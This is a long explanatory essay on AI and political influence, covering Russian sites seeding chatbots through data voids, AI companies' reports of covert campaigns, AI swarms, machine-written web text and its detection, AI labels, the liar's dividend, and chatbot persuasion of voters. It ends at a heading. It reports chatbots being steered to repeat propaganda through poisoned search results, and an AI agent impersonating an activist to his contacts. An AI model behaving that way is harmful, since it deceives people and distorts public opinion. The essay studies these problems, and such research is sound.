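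The choice of questions probably explains much of the gap. Al Jazeera's *Is Russia really ‘grooming’ Western AI?*, an opinion piece, objects that NewsGuard wrote two-thirds of its prompts to provoke falsehoods or to present them as facts. According to the article, NewsGuard also counted answers as disinformation when they only urged caution about an unverified claim, and it did not release its prompts, so nobody could repeat the test. But 13 prompts are too few to give a precise rate, and the two teams tested different sets of chatbots.

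Alyukov and colleagues blame the errors on "data voids", subjects on which reliable sources have published little. A chatbot searching for an obscure claim may find only the sites that invented it. Lawfare argues that propagandists can exploit these gaps by repeating a story across many fringe sites until it dominates the results. Both explanations can be true, since a campaign can fill a gap that arose innocently. Both also imply that chatbots are more reliable on a major, widely reported battle than on a rumour about one village.

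Neither test measured how many people ask about such things. Suppose that 1 in every 1,000 questions put to chatbots concerns a claim of this kind. Out of 100,000 questions, 100 would then be at risk, and the chatbots would repeat a falsehood in

100 × 0.33 = 33 answers by NewsGuard's rate, or 100 × 0.05 = 5 by the later one

The network's volume is therefore well documented, while its reach through chatbots is largely a guess and its effect on opinion is unknown.

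### What AI companies found in 2026

AI companies can sometimes see a covert campaign as it develops, because the operators use the companies' models to write the material. Anthropic's report describes nine operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The table lists five of them.

| Operation | Volume | Known reach | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts supporting Kenya's government | Batches of 50 | None outside the network itself | One |
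| Fake news sites run by a French advertising agency | 8,913 articles on about 70 sites | Little engagement from real people | Two |
| Platform aimed at Malaysian voters | About 1,000 fake accounts | No evidence of reaching real communities | Two |
| One man's fake news for rural Bangladesh | At least 300 false stories | Videos on several platforms, with no sign of a wider audience | Three |
| Russian-run content in the Central African Republic | Daily output | A radio station and local news outlets | Four |

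The French agency's case shows that a high volume of text can achieve little. The agency published in about 20 languages, sold its services to clients with opposing politics, and had more than 250 fake accounts commenting on its stories, yet Anthropic found little sign of real readers. Anthropic intervened before the network had built an audience, so it might have done better with more time. Across all nine cases, state media gave campaigns the widest real reach because it already had listeners.

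View counts can also be unreliable. The Malaysian platform's operators had software that recorded millions of views for one senior official's account. The same software could generate artificial views, and somebody once asked for a million of them for the prime minister. Anthropic could not verify the figures.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a user linked to Rybar, a Russian network, who had ChatGPT write seven posts from one prompt. Investigators found six of them on X under different accounts. The most popular, from an account with more than 600,000 followers, had over 150,000 views, while the least popular, from an account with 827 followers, had 57. The posts differed in wording, so this was not a controlled test, but audience size is by far the most likely explanation for the gap.

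The same report covers a Chinese police unit that described its work as "cyber special operations". In one status report, the unit recorded more than 50,000 posts on over 200 Western platforms, of which fewer than 150 had received over 300 shares or comments. That is

150 ÷ 50,000 = 0.3 per cent

at most, and it comes from people who had every reason to impress their superiors.

Much of the unit's work, however, was harassing Chinese dissidents, which did not depend on persuading the public. It used abusive replies, false complaints to platforms and, in one case, a fake obituary. In its reports, the unit claimed that some dissidents had posted less or stopped altogether. OpenAI could not confirm all of this, but such harassment can succeed even if only the target sees it, and it would score very low on a scale of public reach.

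### Borrowing the reach of real institutions

Later in 2026, OpenAI reported campaigns built around institutions that looked respectable. *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a supposed expert institute in Israel whose ranking of countries by "sovereignty" favored Russia. Investigators checked 36 articles on the institute's website and found that 34 were copies of other people's work. The campaign used ChatGPT only to write posts and replies promoting the institute. Most of these had few views, though related Telegram channels had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each.

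A more successful operation came to light in October. Russians secretly controlled a "Social Research Center" in Latin America and used it mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation there. OpenAI placed the operation in Category Five, the first it had disrupted at that level, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). But the operators used ChatGPT mostly to write reports to their superiors, though they also used it to make fake leaked documents. Much of what the centre published was original research by local employees who apparently did not know they were working for Russians, according to Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026).

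An Iranian operation exposed at the same time placed nearly 100 articles in real news outlets under the names of invented journalists, according to CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation* (2026). The operation used ChatGPT to help edit the articles and pitch them to editors. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) reports that stories planted in established media seemed to reach more people than fake social media accounts did.

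The operation with the widest reach therefore depended more on people and news outlets than on machine-written text. Editors' decisions about what to publish still determined who reached a large audience, although in these cases the editors did not know whom they were helping.

### What the companies cannot see

These reports probably miss some of the most effective campaigns. A company sees only what people do with its own models, and the Chinese unit also used models that it could run on its own computers. Once material leaves Claude, Anthropic must rely on public sources and other companies to follow it. Undetected campaigns do not appear in any report, so the low reach of the known cases does not prove that every campaign fails.

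The companies also have their own interests. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) described Chinese accounts that posed as Americans and blamed AI data centres for higher electricity bills. CyberScoop points out that OpenAI is not neutral on that subject, because it has been raising money to build data centres. OpenAI did not exaggerate the threat here, since it found little or no engagement and did not claim that foreigners had caused Americans' objections to data centres.

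Governments could check the companies, but the United States is now less able to. According to Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025), the FBI, the State Department and the cybersecurity agency CISA have each cut the offices that exchanged information with companies about foreign campaigns. None of the company reports measured whether a campaign changed anyone's opinion. Measuring this would require surveying people who had seen the material and comparable people who had not.

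### The warning about AI swarms

In early 2026 *Science* published a warning that future campaigns could work differently. The preprint, *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025), describes "swarms" of AI agents that coordinate with one another, join online communities and create a false consensus. Maria Ressa, the journalist who interviewed Harari in London, is a co-author.

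*Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026), a study of the risks in Africa, defines a swarm as coordinated, persistent and adaptive. In the high street example, the 12 invented residents would share an aim, keep their identities and histories for months, and change their approach in response to their neighbours. The developer would not have to write or schedule anything. The French agency's network does not fit this definition, because it mass-produced articles to a fixed format. Publishing near-identical articles within three minutes of one another helped expose it, a mistake an adaptive swarm might avoid.

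Language models can already write convincing propaganda cheaply, as the DCWeekly study found, and AI agents can already work in teams. The rest of the warning is a forecast that somebody will combine these abilities into swarms that run themselves and shift the beliefs of whole populations. Schroeder and colleagues write that the eventual impact is "not predetermined". As of October 2026, *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* found no clear evidence that fully autonomous swarms were running influence operations at scale.

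In 2025 Anthropic described a commercial service that used Claude to run more than 100 social media accounts and make tactical decisions about how they engaged with others. The accounts reached tens of thousands of real accounts, according to Security Boulevard's *Anthropic Outlines How Bad Actors Abuse Its Claude AI Models* (2025), but it is not known whether they persuaded anyone. In 2026 Anthropic found a network linked to an exiled Iranian opposition group whose members shared an AI agent with long-term memory. The agent imitated a real activist and talked with his contacts, who apparently did not know AI was involved. A committee still approved the network's content, and Anthropic rated its reach as Category Two.

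Other warnings rest on tests of what is technically possible. *Beyond Spam Bots*, from the NATO-accredited research centre NATO StratCom COE, predicts automated campaigns that adjust their own tactics with little human oversight. It tests whether eight language models would carry out parts of such a campaign. Such tests provide evidence of what the models can do, but they don't measure effects on public opinion because no members of the public are involved.

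A swarm would also need an audience. A thousand fake accounts that follow one another add no real readers, and the Rybar posts suggest that good text from an unknown account goes almost unseen. A swarm could solve part of this problem by joining communities where people already talk, and the Zurich experiment makes that plausible. Small communities would be the easiest to mislead. Twelve invented residents were enough to produce a 63 per cent majority in a discussion with 20 real ones, but with 20,000 real people and the same division of opinion, a swarm would need 12,000. Fewer moderators and investigators watch a town's online group than a national election, so a swarm there might go unnoticed for longer.

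## What happens to trust when any text may be machine-made?

Businesses, job applicants and people posting under their own names use language models, as covert campaigns do, and often don't say so. Readers who cannot tell which text is machine-written may come to doubt everything they read, or rely more on who is speaking. The effect depends partly on how much machine-written text they encounter.

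### How much text machines write

In 2022 Europol, the EU's police agency, estimated that AI would generate 90 per cent of online content by 2026, according to Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025). The actual share is far lower. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) analysed 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and estimated that about 24 per cent of pages in August 2026 contained text that AI had written or edited. The share was near zero before 2022 and has recently grown by about 8 percentage points a year.

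In *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) at Pew Research Center found signs of AI authorship on 10 per cent of English-language pages in July 2026, and on over a third of those published since ChatGPT's release. The first figure is lower because it includes many pages that people wrote before ChatGPT existed. The second covers only pages with a publication date in their code, which Pew puts at 10 to 15 per cent of the total. *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*, a study of articles alone by the marketing agency Graphite, found that AI was the main author of half of new English-language articles in early 2026, a share that had barely changed in a year.

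Some of these estimates conflict. Visokay and colleagues put the AI share of English-only pages at 33 per cent, while Pew put it at 10 per cent, although both teams used the same archive and main detector. They probably set the detector differently. It flagged about 1 per cent of pages from before ChatGPT for Pew and 4.5 per cent for Visokay's team, and nearly all of those flags must be mistakes. A more sensitive setting catches more lightly edited text but also raises more false alarms, which Visokay and colleagues corrected for.

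### How detectors work and err

Some detectors learn from labelled examples of human and machine writing, much as a spam filter learns from labelled emails. Others measure how predictable a text is to a language model, because models tend to choose likely words. Both kinds make mistakes, but researchers who know the error rates can correct an overall estimate:

true share = (share flagged − false alarm rate) ÷ (detection rate − false alarm rate)

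Suppose a detector flags 20 per cent of a set of pages. It wrongly flags 5 per cent of human-written pages and catches 70 per cent of machine-written ones. The corrected share is

(20 − 5) ÷ (70 − 5) ≈ 23 per cent

In a test on languages other than English, the main detector that Visokay and colleagues used caught only 36 per cent of machine-written texts. With that detection rate, the same flags would imply

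(20 − 5) ÷ (36 − 5) ≈ 48 per cent

Estimates for non-English pages therefore depend heavily on a detection rate that researchers have measured in only a few languages. Detectors also perform poorly on short texts. This detector needs at least 50 words, which rules out many comments and replies.

Correcting an average does not help a writer whose work a detector wrongly flags. In October 2026 the Caine Prize for African Writing put its winning story under review after a journalist reported that a commercial detector had flagged nearly all of the text. The author denied using AI. False positives can be rare, and one commercial detector flagged only 2 of 20,100 pages from before 2022, but a flag alone cannot show that a particular writer cheated.

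### What people read

Much machine-written text has few readers. Visokay and colleagues found it on 27.5 per cent of pages from the least-linked websites, which include small businesses and personal sites, but on only 11.6 per cent of pages from the most-linked ones. They also cite an audit of 186,000 articles from 1,500 American newspapers in summer 2025, which detected AI use in about 9 per cent, mostly in small local papers. Graphite's *How Does AI-Generated Content Perform in Search and Answer Engines?* reports that AI wrote only 14 per cent of the articles that ranked in Google's search results. For people who read mainly what they find through search or in national newspapers, the machine-written share is therefore much smaller than it is across everything published.

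Social media can have the opposite effect. Pangram, an AI detection company, analysed about a million posts that users of its browser extension scrolled past between April and June 2026. The Decoder's *LinkedIn is the undisputed king of long-form AI slop* gives the share that the detector classified as fully AI-written.

| Platform | Posts of 50 to 250 words | Posts of over 250 words |
|---|---|---|
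| LinkedIn | 30% | 41% |
| Medium | 28% | 31% |
| X | 9% | 29% |
| Reddit | 3% | 13% |
| Substack | 12% | 10% |

Max Spero, Pangram's chief executive, told 404 Media for *LinkedIn and X Are Flooded With AI Spam, Browsing Data Suggests* that people who install an AI detector probably avoid AI content, so other readers may see more of it. People had written 98 per cent of the Reddit replies, so conversation seems to have changed less than publishing.

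AI-written posts on LinkedIn do not seem to put readers off. In *AI writing on social media is associated with greater engagement and productivity*, Wu, Ng and colleagues (2026) scored 995,629 LinkedIn posts for AI use on a scale from 0 to 1 and compared each author's posts with one another. A post that scored 0.1 higher received 1.5 per cent more reactions and comments. Most of this difference arose because AI-assisted posts were longer and contained fewer links, both of which were associated with more engagement. People may also use AI on the posts they care about most, which could explain part of the difference. Readers can also like a post without believing it, and the study is especially weak evidence about belief in political posts, since only 1.6 per cent of posts by the heaviest AI users were about politics.

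### When careful writing costs nothing

Readers have long treated the effort in a text as evidence about its author. Suppose 100 residents write to a councillor asking for the high street to be closed to cars. Half are sincere and the other half are doing the developer a favour. A careful letter takes an evening to write. Of the sincere residents, 80 per cent write one, compared with 20 per cent of the rest. The councillor receives

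50 × 0.8 = 40 careful letters from sincere residents, and 50 × 0.2 = 10 from the others

A careful letter is therefore sincere 40 times out of 50, or 80 per cent of the time. Now suppose a chatbot lets both groups send a careful letter 80 per cent of the time. The councillor receives 40 from each group, so a careful letter is sincere only 50 per cent of the time, the same chance he would have given it before reading it.

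The sincere residents lose influence even if they never use a chatbot. They send the same 40 careful letters as before, but the councillor has less reason to believe them. He also has less reason to dismiss careless letters, because half of them are now sincere, up from 20 per cent.

In 1973, the economist Michael Spence set out the principle that an action reveals a quality, such as sincerity or skill, only if it is harder for people who lack that quality. Facts that a reader can check keep their value even if a machine wrote the text. If a baker writes to a councillor that delivery lorries cannot reach her shop by the back lane, the councillor can go and look.

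### Job applications before and after ChatGPT

In *Making Talk Cheap*, the economists Galdin and Silbert (2025) measured this loss on Freelancer.com, a website where employers hire people for short online jobs. Each applicant names a price and writes a short proposal, much like a cover letter. Galdin and Silbert studied 2.7 million applications for about 61,000 coding jobs posted between January 2021 and July 2024. They used a language model to score each proposal from 0 to 18, mainly on how closely it responded to the particular job.

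Before ChatGPT, applicants who spent longer on a proposal tailored it better, and those who put in more effort were more likely to complete the job successfully if hired. In 2023, the website introduced its own AI tool for writing proposals. Among proposals written with the tool, the better-tailored ones had taken less time. Tailoring also stopped predicting who would complete the job.

Employers came to value tailored proposals less. Before ChatGPT, a proposal one standard deviation better tailored helped an applicant as much as cutting the price by $25.67. By 2024, it helped only as much as a $14.85 cut. Scores had also spread out, so a standard deviation covered more points on the scale, and the value per point fell more steeply, from about $9 to about $3.

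Meanwhile, employers' choices depended more on applicants' reputation scores, which the website calculates mostly from past work there. The value of a score one standard deviation higher rose from about $28 to about $46. Employers may have relied more on track records because they could learn less from proposals. But the website lists applicants with higher scores first, and the average job now attracted 63 applications instead of 29, so employers may also have favoured applicants near the top of a longer list.

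Galdin and Silbert then simulated the pre-ChatGPT market without written proposals. In the simulation, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19 per cent less often and the least able fifth 14 per cent more often. This is an extreme case, since real proposals kept some of their value. The fall in that value is better evidence, although it comes from comparing two periods, and other changes on the website may have contributed.

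### Whether readers can recognise machine text

Careful writing is no longer informative because most readers cannot tell when a machine produced it. In *Can Humans Tell?* (2026), 1,054 people judged whether news items came from a human or a machine, and they gave both kinds almost the same scores. The result held for all six language models tested, including some far smaller than the leading ones. Each person made only about two judgements, so the study could not show whether a few people could reliably tell the difference.

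Practice may help readers notice machine-made text. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) compared 28 readers trained in creative writing with 516 college-educated general readers. They saw pairs of passages, one by a human and one by an AI model working from ordinary prompts. The trained readers strongly preferred the human writing, while the general readers more often rated the AI's writing higher for quality. The trained readers evidently noticed a difference that the others missed or liked, though preferring a passage is not the same as identifying its author. Further training on books made the AI's writing more appealing, so even experts may not keep this advantage.

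### What an AI label does to belief

Publishers can label machine-made text for readers who cannot recognise it. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) tested such labels on a representative sample of British adults. People judged a text less accurate when it carried an AI label, whether the text was one-sided or balanced, but the label had few wider effects.

People treat an AI label as a warning that a text may be false, though the label only describes how the text was made. Wu and colleagues cite experiments in which people rated headlines labelled as AI-generated as less accurate and were less willing to share them, even when the headlines were true or a human had written them. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) describes a similar problem with images. Labels on AI-generated images made people less likely to believe false claims that came with them, but also made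 people more doubtful of true claims with labelled images and more likely to believe false claims with human-made ones.

Labels can also reduce trust in the publisher. *Unspectacular Feed* cites 13 experiments by Schilke and Reimann in which people who disclosed using AI were trusted less, whether or not disclosure was required. In another study, detailed notes about how a news organisation used AI led more readers to check sources but reduced trust and subscriptions, even though participants had said they preferred detailed notes.

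A newspaper that discloses its use of AI therefore risks losing readers, while one that doesn't will usually go undetected. This gives honest publishers a reason to stop disclosing and creates a problem for laws that require labels.

The penalty for AI labels is not universal. In an experiment by Boissin and colleagues, a chatbot weakened conspiracy beliefs about equally whether people thought they were talking to an AI or an expert. Those participants could judge the evidence presented in the conversation, whereas someone reading a headline has little besides the label to judge it by.

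People who distrust text written by AI may still trust AI to judge whether news is accurate. In *AI Credibility Signals Outrank Institutions and Engagement in Shaping News Perception* (2025), participants saw news with a verdict from ChatGPT, ranging from "accurate" to "inaccurate". Their own ratings closely followed the verdict. It influenced them more than the institution behind the news or the news's popularity did, though they responded differently when the verdict concerned their own political side.

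### The liar's dividend

Doubt about what is real can help people who have something to hide, because real evidence can then be dismissed as fake. The legal scholars Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron called this benefit the liar's dividend. *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (2026) gives the example of a military commander on trial who appears on video giving an unlawful order. He can claim that somebody cloned his voice. Even if the judges do not believe him, the claim may help him, for instance by forcing the prosecution to spend time proving that the video is genuine.

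*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) treats the liar's dividend as a calculation, in which the credibility of a denial equals the probability that the evidence is fake. Suppose a recording emerges of a council leader promising a developer a contract. If residents think 2 in every 100 such recordings are fake, they will give his denial a 2 per cent chance of being true, and if they come to think 30 in 100 are fake, that chance rises to 30 per cent. Their estimate can rise without any increase in forgeries, so alarming news stories about fakes could help a liar as much as the fakes themselves.

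In *The Liar's Dividend*, the political scientists Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno tested whether politicians benefit from calling true stories fake. They ran five survey experiments on more than 15,000 American adults, who learned about a real political scandal and then read an invented response from the politician. Calling the story fake won back some support, more than apologising or staying silent did. This worked against written reports but largely failed against video.

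Politicians could deny written reports long before language models existed, so this part of the liar's dividend does not depend on AI. Video was harder to deny, but the experiments took place before AI-made video became as convincing as it is now, so the same denial might work better today. The false denials did not reduce participants' general trust in the media, which suggests that a liar can benefit from doubt about one story without making people distrust the news as a whole.

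### General distrust or a return to familiar sources

Some writers expect people to stop believing anything they have not seen for themselves, while others expect them to fall back on people they know, established news outlets and face-to-face contact. The blog post *As social networks fill up with AI slop* takes the more hopeful view, predicting that trusted relationships and communities will win.

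There is little sign yet of general distrust. *Can Humans Tell?* identified a group of "Skeptics" who gave everything low trust, whoever had written it, but a single survey cannot show whether such people are becoming more common or whether AI made them sceptical. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) found that people still asked strangers on Reddit for information as often as before, and that machine-written answers did not build up faster in the communities where they asked.

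The best evidence for a return to familiar sources is the growing value of reputation on Freelancer.com, although longer lists of applicants may explain some of that growth. Social media companies also seem to expect demand for human writing. 404 Media reports that Reddit has run advertisements with the slogan "people are best", and that LinkedIn no longer builds an AI writing assistant into its post button. These decisions reflect what the companies think their users want, but they don't show whom the users trust.

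So far the evidence slightly favours a return to familiar sources, but mainly when a mistake would have serious consequences. An employer about to pay a stranger has a reason to check their past work, whereas someone scrolling through LinkedIn can enjoy a post without caring who wrote it. None of these studies measured whether people are meeting face to face more often or going back to established newspapers.

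A return to judging writers by reputation would also favor people who are already well known over equally capable people who are not. A newcomer to Freelancer.com could once make up for a missing track record by writing a thoughtful proposal. Relying on reputation would protect established politicians, scholars and editors from both human rivals and machines that write as well as they do.

People may also ask an AI to decide what is trustworthy. The participants who followed ChatGPT's verdicts over the reputation of news institutions were already doing this. Their behavior resembles Harari's prediction that people will stop trusting one another and trust only algorithms. But they were rating headlines in a study, where accepting a wrong verdict had no consequences for them.

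## Are political leaders and the press losing their influence?

Political leaders and the press can lose their audience, the public's trust or their ability to change minds, and one loss doesn't always bring the others. A newspaper can keep readers who no longer believe it, and a politician can persuade voters who distrust them. Claims that leaders and the press are losing influence often fail to separate these losses. Harari's prediction that machines will take over the power of words is mainly about the ability to change minds, but most of the figures people cite to support it measure audience or trust.

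A messenger's party can affect people's trust much more than their opinions. *Partisanship overcomes framing in shaping solar geoengineering perceptions* reports an experiment in which Americans received information about cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight. On a scale from 0 to 10, Republicans trusted a messenger from their own party 1.03 points more than one from the other party, and Democrats 1.26 points more. Support for the technology rose by 0.37 and 0.41 points, about a third as much.

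### Trust in the press fell before chatbots existed

The polling company Gallup first asked Americans in 1972 how much they trust newspapers, television and radio to report the news fully, accurately and fairly. The table shows the share who answered "a great deal" or "a fair amount", using figures from Gallup's *Media Confidence in U.S. Matches 2016 Record Low* and *Americans' Trust in Media Remains at Trend Low*, and from Fortune (2025).

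| Year | Share who trust the mass media |
|---|---|
| 1972 | 68% |
| 2016 | 32% |
| 2020 | 40% |
| 2021 | 36% |
| 2022 | 34% |
| 2023 | 32% |
| 2024 | 31% |
| 2025 | 28% |

Trust fell 40 points between 1972 and 2025, and 34 of those points were lost by the 2022 poll, before OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. The decline did not speed up after the release, as trust fell 6 points in the two years before it and 6 in the three years after. Trust had also dropped to 32 per cent in 2016 and then partly recovered, so a low reading need not be permanent.

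Politics explains the pattern better than technology does. Axios' *Media trust hits new low across the political spectrum* (2025) reports that 51 per cent of Democrats but only 8 per cent of Republicans trusted the mass media in 2025, and dates the unusually wide gap to Donald Trump's election in 2016. Both groups had access to the same chatbots. AI may still have contributed to the last few points of decline, for instance by making readers suspect that a machine wrote what they were reading, but a national poll cannot separate its effect from that of other events in those years.

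The share of Americans with no trust at all in the media rose from 27 per cent in 2016 to 39 per cent in 2023, then fell to 34 per cent in 2025, even as trust declined overall. More people now say they have "not very much" trust, so the press still has some chance of convincing them.

### Few people get their news from chatbots

The Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre at Oxford, asks people in dozens of countries where they get their news. Its *Digital News Report 2026* found that 10 per cent of people use chatbots for news each week, up from 7 per cent a year earlier, according to Press Gazette's *News publishing trends for 2026*. The figure was 16 per cent among people under 35 and 7 per cent among older people. Use doubled from a low base in some countries, reaching 12 per cent in Greece, but stayed at 6 per cent in the United States and 4 per cent in Britain.

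The two countries where researchers have done most of the work on AI persuasion are therefore among those where few people get news from chatbots. Those who do may still read a newspaper, so newspapers have not necessarily lost them as readers.

The report suggests distrust of chatbots may help keep their use low. Across all the countries, a fifth of people said they trust chatbots' answers, while 37 per cent trust the news in general. Distrust of the press has evidently not made people trust chatbots instead.

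But the question about news misses some of what chatbots have taken over. McQue cites a Pew survey in which about half of American adults used chatbots and about 42 per cent of those users searched for information with them. That comes to

0.5 × 0.42 ≈ 21 per cent of adults

which is more than three times the share who use chatbots for news each week. The surveys asked different questions, so the comparison is rough. Still, people look up many things that they would not call news but that newspapers used to tell them, such as when an election takes place or what a new tax will cost.

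The press is losing more of its audience to growing indifference to news, which the Reuters Institute has measured. This indifference probably has little to do with AI, since people who have lost interest in the news are unlikely to have switched to asking a chatbot about it.

### Readers who never reach the newspaper

Search engines increasingly answer questions with an AI summary above the list of links. Suppose a resident searches for the date of the council's vote on closing the high street, and the summary takes the date from an article by the only reporter who covers the council. The resident has her answer, so she doesn't open the article. The newspaper loses a visit, some advertising income and the chance to sell her a subscription, but what she believes about the vote still came from its reporter.

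In this case the press has lost audience but kept its influence over what people believe. However, the editor has lost control over presentation. On the newspaper's own page, the resident might have seen a headline about shopkeepers' objections and a second article about the developer who stands to profit. The summary leaves both out. Giannouris and colleagues found that language models can make a set of facts look more favourable just by changing their order and wording.

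Chatbots still get much of their information about current events from the press. Their training data includes news articles, and they search the web for anything more recent. They can rearrange what reporters have found, but they cannot attend a council meeting or phone a property developer. If newspapers lose enough income to AI summaries, they will employ fewer reporters, and chatbots will have to rely more on whoever still publishes for free. That may be the candidates themselves in a local race, or the Pravda network when the subject is a rumour about the war in Ukraine.

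Some chatbots pass on what they find more accurately than others, and accuracy also depends on the question. In the 2026 tests of voting information, error rates ranged from zero to a third of answers. Those questions had official answers that anyone could look up. News is harder because the facts are newer and sources contradict one another.

### Chatbots that argued for presidential candidates

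The most direct evidence about political leaders comes from *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Rand and colleagues, *Nature*, December 2025), which tested whether talking with a chatbot could change people's views of candidates in three national elections.

Participants first rated their preference between two candidates on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers then randomly assigned each participant a chatbot that argued for one of the two. According to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), the chatbots were instructed to be positive, respectful and factual, and to acknowledge the other person's views. The conversation lasted three rounds, or about six minutes. Participants knew that they were talking to an AI and that it would try to persuade them. Because each chatbot's candidate was chosen at random, the experiments did not push opinion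 towards either side overall.

The table shows how far the chatbots moved people who had started out on the other side.

| Election | Participants | Candidate the chatbot promoted | Shift among opponents (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 2024 | 2,306 | Kamala Harris | 3.9 |
| United States, 2024 | (same group) | Donald Trump | 1.5 |
| Canada, 2025 | 1,530 | Mark Carney or Pierre Poilievre | About 10 |
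| Poland, 2025 | 2,118 | Rafał Trzaskowski or Karol Nawrocki | About 10 |

Waldron (2026) reports in *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* that the shift towards Harris was about four times the effect of advertisements tested in the 2016 and 2020 campaigns. David Rand, a senior author on the study, called the results in Canada and Poland "shockingly large", but told Scientific American that the American result was "not a huge effect". When a chatbot promoted a candidate whom the participant already preferred, it strengthened that preference only slightly.

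A 10-point shift does not necessarily change a vote. On a scale from 0 (complete support for Poilievre) to 100 (complete support for Carney), a Canadian who moved from 15 to 25 would still prefer Poilievre. Rand's estimate of changed votes is therefore more informative. News Central TV's *AI Chatbots Can Sway Voters, Studies Find* reports that about one respondent in 10 in Canada and Poland, and about one in 25 in the United States, gave a different voting intention afterwards. Some of this effect would have faded before election day. In the American experiment, held two months before the vote, about a third of the effect remained a month later.

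The Spokesman-Review quotes one of these conversations. A chatbot told a voter who leaned towards Harris that Trump's tax cuts and deregulation, whatever their results, showed that he kept his promises. The voter replied, "I should have been more open-minded about Trump."

Facts again seemed to account for much of the chatbots' persuasive effect. The researchers rated the chatbots' use of 27 rhetorical strategies, and *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) lists providing factual information among the strongest predictors of success. Emotional appeals and direct calls to vote were less effective. When the researchers stopped a chatbot from using facts, its effect fell by more than half, according to *AI can change political opinions* (Petrova, 2025). Arguments about policy also persuaded people more than arguments about a candidate's personality.

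Most of the claims were accurate, but in all three countries the chatbots made more inaccurate claims when they promoted the right-leaning candidate. Politically balanced panels of ordinary people confirmed this, which answers the objection that the automated fact-checker was biased. Gordon Pennycook, another senior author, points out that right-wing social media users also share more inaccurate information than left-wing users. The models may have picked up the difference from their training text.

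### Why the effect was smaller in the United States

An obvious explanation is that American voters are more loyal to their parties. Another experiment supports this. About 500 people in Massachusetts discussed a ballot measure on legalising psychedelic drugs, an issue on which party labels offered little guidance. Vargiu and Nai report shifts of more than 10 points, and Petrova reports nearly 15 among people who had been sceptical of the chatbot's side. Americans are evidently not resistant to chatbots in general.

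But voters also knew far more about Trump than about psychedelics policy. He had been president for four years and had run twice before, so a chatbot could tell them little new about him. Carney had entered elected politics only in 2025. Familiarity would produce the same pattern as party loyalty, and the experiments cannot separate their effects. Party loyalty also does not easily explain the Polish result, because Poland's two main political camps are bitter rivals too.

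In these experiments, the chatbots moved support from one politician to another, which doesn't show that politicians as a group are losing influence. Carney gained support at Poilievre's expense, but whichever of them won would hold the same office with the same powers. The result is more worrying for a leader whose opponents have better chatbots than for leaders in general. It also depends on voters agreeing to talk to the chatbots, which is the usual difficulty with using them in campaigns.

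### Does a leader's word protect followers from arguments?

An influential theory holds that party cues work by activating supporters' loyalty, which makes them dismiss opposing arguments. If so, leaders' influence would be well protected against AI persuasion, because supporters who knew their leader's position would dismiss an AI's arguments against it.

*Research finds Americans are more receptive to counter-partisan messages than previously thought* (2023) describes a test of the theory that Ben Tappin, Adam Berinsky and David Rand ran in September 2021 on more than 5,000 Americans who had voted for Trump or Joe Biden. Participants gave their opinions on several of 24 policy issues on a seven-point scale, after seeing their leader's position, a paragraph of arguments against it, both or neither. Some Trump voters, for example, learned that Trump supported waterboarding terrorist suspects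 and read that the CIA had concluded such methods rarely produced reliable intelligence.

The leader's position moved people towards the leader and the arguments moved them away, but neither weakened the other. In an invented example, a group's average support for waterboarding is 4.0. Trump's position raises it by 0.5 and the arguments lower it by 0.3. People who see both end at

4.0 + 0.5 − 0.3 = 4.2

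*Have we become too partisan to be swayed*, which Tappin and Rand wrote for the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, reports that supporters treated the leader's view and the arguments as two separate pieces of evidence. If loyalty had made supporters ignore the arguments, as Tappin and Rand had more or less expected, they would have ended at 4.5.

Brailey and Kelly (2024), in *A Robustness Reproduction of Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023)*, independently checked the analysis and confirmed the result. However, the experiment gave leaders less opportunity to persuade than they have in life, because participants saw only the leaders' positions. Real leaders also explain their positions, and friendly broadcasters repeat those explanations for weeks.

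By contrast, Druckman, Peterson and Slothuus (2013), in *How Elite Partisan Polarization Affects Public Opinion Formation*, found in experiments on oil drilling and immigration that when the parties were polarised, people relied more on party endorsements and less on substantive information, and became more confident in their opinions. This would help explain the small American effect in Lin and colleagues' experiments. The later study of 24 issues is better evidence of how people usually respond than these experiments on two, but a presidential election is more polarised than most of those 24 issues.

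Leaders' cues may also be weaker in practice than in most experiments. Skytte (2025), in *The effect of real-news party cues*, took 70 real news articles about political proposals and made a second version of each that left out party politicians' positions. Across 12,177 Americans, the cues had mostly modest effects. Real articles tend to describe policies in more detail than the single sentence an experimenter provides, and that detail seems to weaken the cues. Tappin and Mckay (2026), in *Estimating the causal effects of cognitive effort and policy information*, found that giving people information about a policy reduced the influence of party cues, but getting them to think harder did not.

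This finding is relevant to chatbots because their main strength is supplying information. A voter who knows nothing about a bill except that her party opposes it will probably oppose it too. If she asks a chatbot what the bill does, her party's position should influence her less, even if the chatbot's answer isn't meant to persuade her. Reading a newspaper article about the bill could have the same effect.

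### What happens when leaders attack the chatbot

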